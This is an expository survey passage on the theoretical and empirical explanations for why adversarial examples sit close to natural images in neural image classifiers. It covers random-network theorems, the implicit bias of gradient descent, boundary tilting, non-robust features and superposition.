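High dimension alone could explain why the boundary is so close if inputs were spread evenly over a sphere or a cube, because any division of such a space into a few sizeable classes leaves most inputs close to another class. But this argument applies to every possible classifier, and Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, object that people classify the same images without being fooled. They conclude that the interesting cases are those in which a robust classifier exists.

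### What random weights are enough to produce

Daniely and Schacham therefore looked for the cause in the network. They considered ReLU networks with random weights, in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that, for any fixed input x, following the gradient almost always changes the sign of the output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved a similar result for wide networks, and needed only one step. Their network computes

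f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aⱼ·max(0, wⱼ·x),

where the sum runs over k hidden units. The entries of each wⱼ are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/n, so wⱼ has a length of about 1, and a coin toss sets each aⱼ to +1 or −1. The input has length √n. The number of units must exceed n by a factor of order log²n, but must stay far below exp(n^0.24), an exponential in roughly the fourth root of n. Then, with probability at least 1 − γ, one step along the gradient changes the sign of f, and the length of that step is at most a constant times √log(1/γ).

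The proof rests on three facts about the surroundings of x.

1. The output is of order 1. It adds up k terms with random signs, which gives a sum of order √k, and the factor 1/√k cancels this growth.
2. The gradient also has a length of order 1, because it is a similar sum of vectors.
3. The gradient hardly changes over distances much smaller than √n. A step of length R typically changes a unit's input, wⱼ·x, by only R/√n, so only units whose input was already near zero can switch.

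Near x, the function is therefore almost linear, and its value and slope are both of order 1, so a step of constant length brings it to zero. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √n is 388, so the step is tiny compared with the input.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers, provided no layer is extremely narrow compared with the others. But they also found that if the depth grows fast enough with the input dimension, a random network computes an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers activation functions other than ReLU.

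Bubeck and colleagues present their theorem as a confirmation of the linear explanation from 2014. It does confirm that explanation for random networks, but these have an obvious reason to be fragile. With an input of length √n and a gradient of length 1, the score could be as high as √n if the weights matched the image well, but it is about 1 because an untrained network's weights match the image no better than chance. Training improves the match, but the theorems do not show by how much.

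The evidence that the result for random networks also holds for trained ones is limited. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, with the images scaled to a length of 28. For most images they found an adversarial example within a few units, while the theory for random networks suggests a distance of about 1. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks keep the nearly linear behaviour of their random initialization after training.

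### Gradient descent can choose a fragile network

Other theorems concern trained networks directly. They show that for some data, a robust network exists but training finds a fragile one.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, considered n-dimensional data in m clusters whose centres have length √n and are almost perpendicular to one another. Each cluster has one of two labels. If there are 10,000 dimensions and 100 very tight clusters, 50 for each label, with exactly perpendicular centres, then the centres have length 100 and are 141 apart. No classifier that labels them correctly can therefore keep all of them more than 71 from its boundary.

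A network with one hidden unit per cluster achieves this. If μⱼ is the centre of cluster j, its unit computes

max(0, 4·μⱼ·x/n − 2),

which is 2 at its own centre and zero at every other. The output adds the units for one label and subtracts those for the other. Near a given centre only one unit is on, so an attacker cannot make use of the other 99 directions.

Another classifier adds up all the centres, each with a plus or minus sign for its label, and uses the sum divided by n as its weights. Its score is +1 or −1 at every centre, so it also classifies all the clusters correctly. But its gradient has length 0.1, so the boundary is only 10 away from each centre. Moving a short distance along all 100 directions at once is enough to change the label.

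Frei and colleagues proved that training with infinitely small gradient steps leads to networks with the second kind of weakness. If a ReLU network with two layers of weights reaches a low enough training loss, and both labels have a fair share of the clusters, a perturbation of length of order √(n/m) changes the label of almost every test example. The best possible network would withstand perturbations of length up to order √n. The trained network still classifies new examples correctly, and making it wider does not make it more robust.

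The boundary lies close to natural images because training favors small weights. As training continues, the weights approach a stationary point of the problem of minimizing total squared weight while fitting every training example. In the example, one unit that responds to all 50 clusters of a label needs only about a seventh of the squared weight of 50 units that respond to one cluster each. For a linear classifier, smaller weights with the same scores mean a larger distance to the boundary. With hidden units, fitting the data with the smallest weights can instead bring the boundary closer.

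The perturbation in the theorem is the signed sum of the centres. It depends on the data but not on the particular image or network, except that its sign depends on the label. The theorem therefore predicts universal perturbations that also transfer between networks, as experiments have found.

An earlier result in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) covered only training examples that are almost perpendicular to one another, which limits their number to about n. In experiments, the same perturbation still changed the labels of almost all examples when the training set was much larger, and the size of the perturbation needed did not depend on the network's width.

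In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analysed how a network trains on perpendicular clusters from small initial weights. They proved that the weights of each hidden unit approach an average of cluster centres, and that more detailed labels prevent this. A network trained to name the cluster, rather than just one of the two labels, learns the centres separately, and we can turn it into a two-label classifier with the best possible order of robustness. They report that finer labels also improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

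Photographs do not form perpendicular clusters, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to them. ImageNet networks learn 1,000 labels, many of them dog breeds, and are still easy to fool. If averaging is the main cause, making them harder to fool would require much finer labels, perhaps for parts of objects. Li and colleagues suggest that real networks may combine many local features into one fragile feature, but their theorem does not cover this case.

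### Directions along which images hardly vary

Tanay and Griffin attribute the closeness to boundary tilting, which can happen when the training images hardly vary along some direction. The training loss then barely depends on the weight that a classifier gives to that direction, so the boundary can tilt until it passes close to all the images while still separating the classes. They measured the tilt of a linear classifier as the angle between its boundary and the plane halfway between the class averages. They found that a stronger penalty on large weights (regularisation) reduced this angle, and they regard the most extreme cases of tilting as a form of overfitting.

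This account fits the tests with grey padding and copied pixels, in which adding dimensions that carried no information made deep networks more fragile. It also suggests how the theorems about random networks could be relevant to trained ones. Gradient descent changes the first layer's weights only along directions that occur in the training data, so without regularisation those weights keep their random starting values in all other directions.

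Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel (2021) gave a related account for deep networks in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They assume that natural images lie on a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Training first pulls the boundary close to this surface, almost parallel to it, because all the training images are there. It then makes shallow dimples in the boundary, so that the boundary passes above images of one class and below images of the other. An attacker can therefore cross the boundary with a short step off the surface.

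The model predicts that adversarial perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the surface of natural images, and that an attacker who has to stay on the surface needs much larger ones. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel approximated the surface with autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images, and confirmed that staying on it requires much larger perturbations. But this test needs a control, because restricting an attacker to any smaller set of dimensions makes perturbations larger. By the rule that Fawzi and colleagues tested, an attacker confined to 128 random dimensions out of 3,072 needs a perturbation about 4.9 times as large. Only a larger increase would be evidence that the surface of natural images is special.

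*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) provides better evidence, using an artificial visual task with a known correct boundary and almost unlimited training data. Ordinary test errors were close to the correct boundary, where the images are also hard for people, but adversarial examples appeared almost everywhere. Keeping the perturbed images on the data manifold removed 90% of the adversarial errors. This could again be partly an effect of having fewer dimensions. But training with Gaussian noise, which thickens the manifold, had a similar effect, and the remaining errors were mostly close to the correct boundary.

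Noise training has helped less with photographs, where Ford and colleagues found only a moderate improvement in robustness. The amount of training data may explain part of the difference, as the 77.5% accuracy on noisy test images suggests that 50,000 photographs are not enough for networks to learn to handle noise.

Frei and colleagues show, using clustered data, that a classifier can be fragile even along directions in which the data vary. Their perturbation is a sum of the cluster centres, so it lies within the space that the centres span.

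### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that much of the network's sensitivity is a reasonable response to the data, whereas all the accounts so far treat it as a defect. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after an attacker has made a small change. Images could contain many useful but non-robust patterns that people do not notice, and training for accuracy alone encourages a network to use them.

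To test this, they built training sets from CIFAR-10 in which the visible content was misleading.

1. They took a photograph, such as a dog, and chose another label, such as cat.
2. They perturbed the photograph slightly until an ordinary network labelled it a cat.
3. They put it into the new training set with the label cat, although it still looked like a dog.

A new network was trained on these pictures and then tested on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network should have learned nothing useful from them.

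| Labels in the training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|
| Correct labels, unaltered images | 95.3% |
| A random target label for each image | 63.3% |
| The next label in a fixed order | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10%. The last row is the strongest evidence because every dog in that training set had the same wrong label. A network that learned from visible content would give every ordinary dog that label and score close to 0%. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned must also be present in real photographs.

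The journal *Distill* published several replies in the same year. Gabriel Goh checked whether visible content of the target class had leaked into the perturbed images. He found a little leakage in the set with random labels, but the set with the fixed order did not seem to benefit from it, so the result from that set stands. Preetum Nakkiran changed the attack so that its perturbations fooled the first network but did not transfer to others. A new network trained on these examples learned almost nothing about the real classes. Only some adversarial examples therefore contain useful features, and the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues does not measure how common these are.

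The account explains transfer well, because networks trained on the same kind of images can learn the same features, but it explains less well why the boundary is so close. A useful feature can have only a slight influence on the output, and the account does not derive how much weight a network gives each feature.

### Features that share directions

Two papers from 2025 look for the cause in how networks store features. A layer with 512 units can represent thousands of features if it gives them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. This works well as long as only a few features are active at once, because each active feature disturbs the others only slightly.

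An attacker can exploit a network that compresses many inputs into fewer dimensions. Suppose a network compresses 5,000 inputs into 512 hidden values, with a random direction of length 1 for each input, and then reads one input back by measuring along its direction. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.035. If an attacker changes each of the other 4,999 inputs by 0.01, matching the signs of the overlaps, the reading changes by about 1.8. It would not change if every input had its own dimension. As before, many small aligned changes add up, but here the small weights are overlaps that arise because there are more inputs than dimensions.

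Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, changed the amount of superposition in small artificial networks and found that robustness changed with it. Adversarial training also reduced superposition in these networks and in a ResNet-18. Gorton and Lewis did not test whether changing superposition in the ResNet-18 changes its robustness, so the result does not show that superposition made that network fragile. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, report that the arrangement of features predicts which perturbations work in artificial networks and in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10.

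Fragility does not require superposition. Frei and colleagues' theorem also covers networks with far more hidden units than clusters, which have room to store every cluster separately but still end up fragile.

### Which answers can be true together?

The relation between noise errors and distance is compatible with every other answer, since it does not depend on why the boundary is close. The training bias and features explanations overlap. In the cluster example, the signed sum of the centres is the attacker's best direction, but it also classifies almost every new example correctly. It is the kind of useful but fragile feature that Ilyas and colleagues describe, and gradient descent learns it even though more robust features are available. The explanations based on random starting weights and boundary tilting can also be combined, if the starting weights persist in directions in which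 the data do not vary.

The explanations disagree mainly over whether the fragile directions contain information about the label. The features account requires them to, while tilting and the dimpled manifold model do not. Measuring how much images vary along these directions cannot show which is right, because a very faint pattern can still differ consistently between cats and dogs. A better test would be to measure unaltered test images along a trained network's perturbation directions and check how well these measurements predict the correct labels. If a new network learns nothing from a set of perturbations, as with Nakkiran's, their directions should fail this test.

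Changing the size of the initial weights would help distinguish between two of the other explanations. If fragility is left over from the random initialization, smaller initial weights should move the boundary away from the images. The theorem of Frei and colleagues predicts that the network will be fragile after any initialization that leads to a low training loss, so in their setting smaller initial weights should not remove the fragility.

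The superposition account still needs an experiment that reduces superposition in a full-size image network without adversarial training and then measures the distance to the boundary. Paiton and colleagues provide a way to measure this distance in many directions at once. They leave for later work how their adversarial directions relate to overfitting, which is central to the tilting account, and to the visual quality of the features, which matters for Ilyas and colleagues' account.
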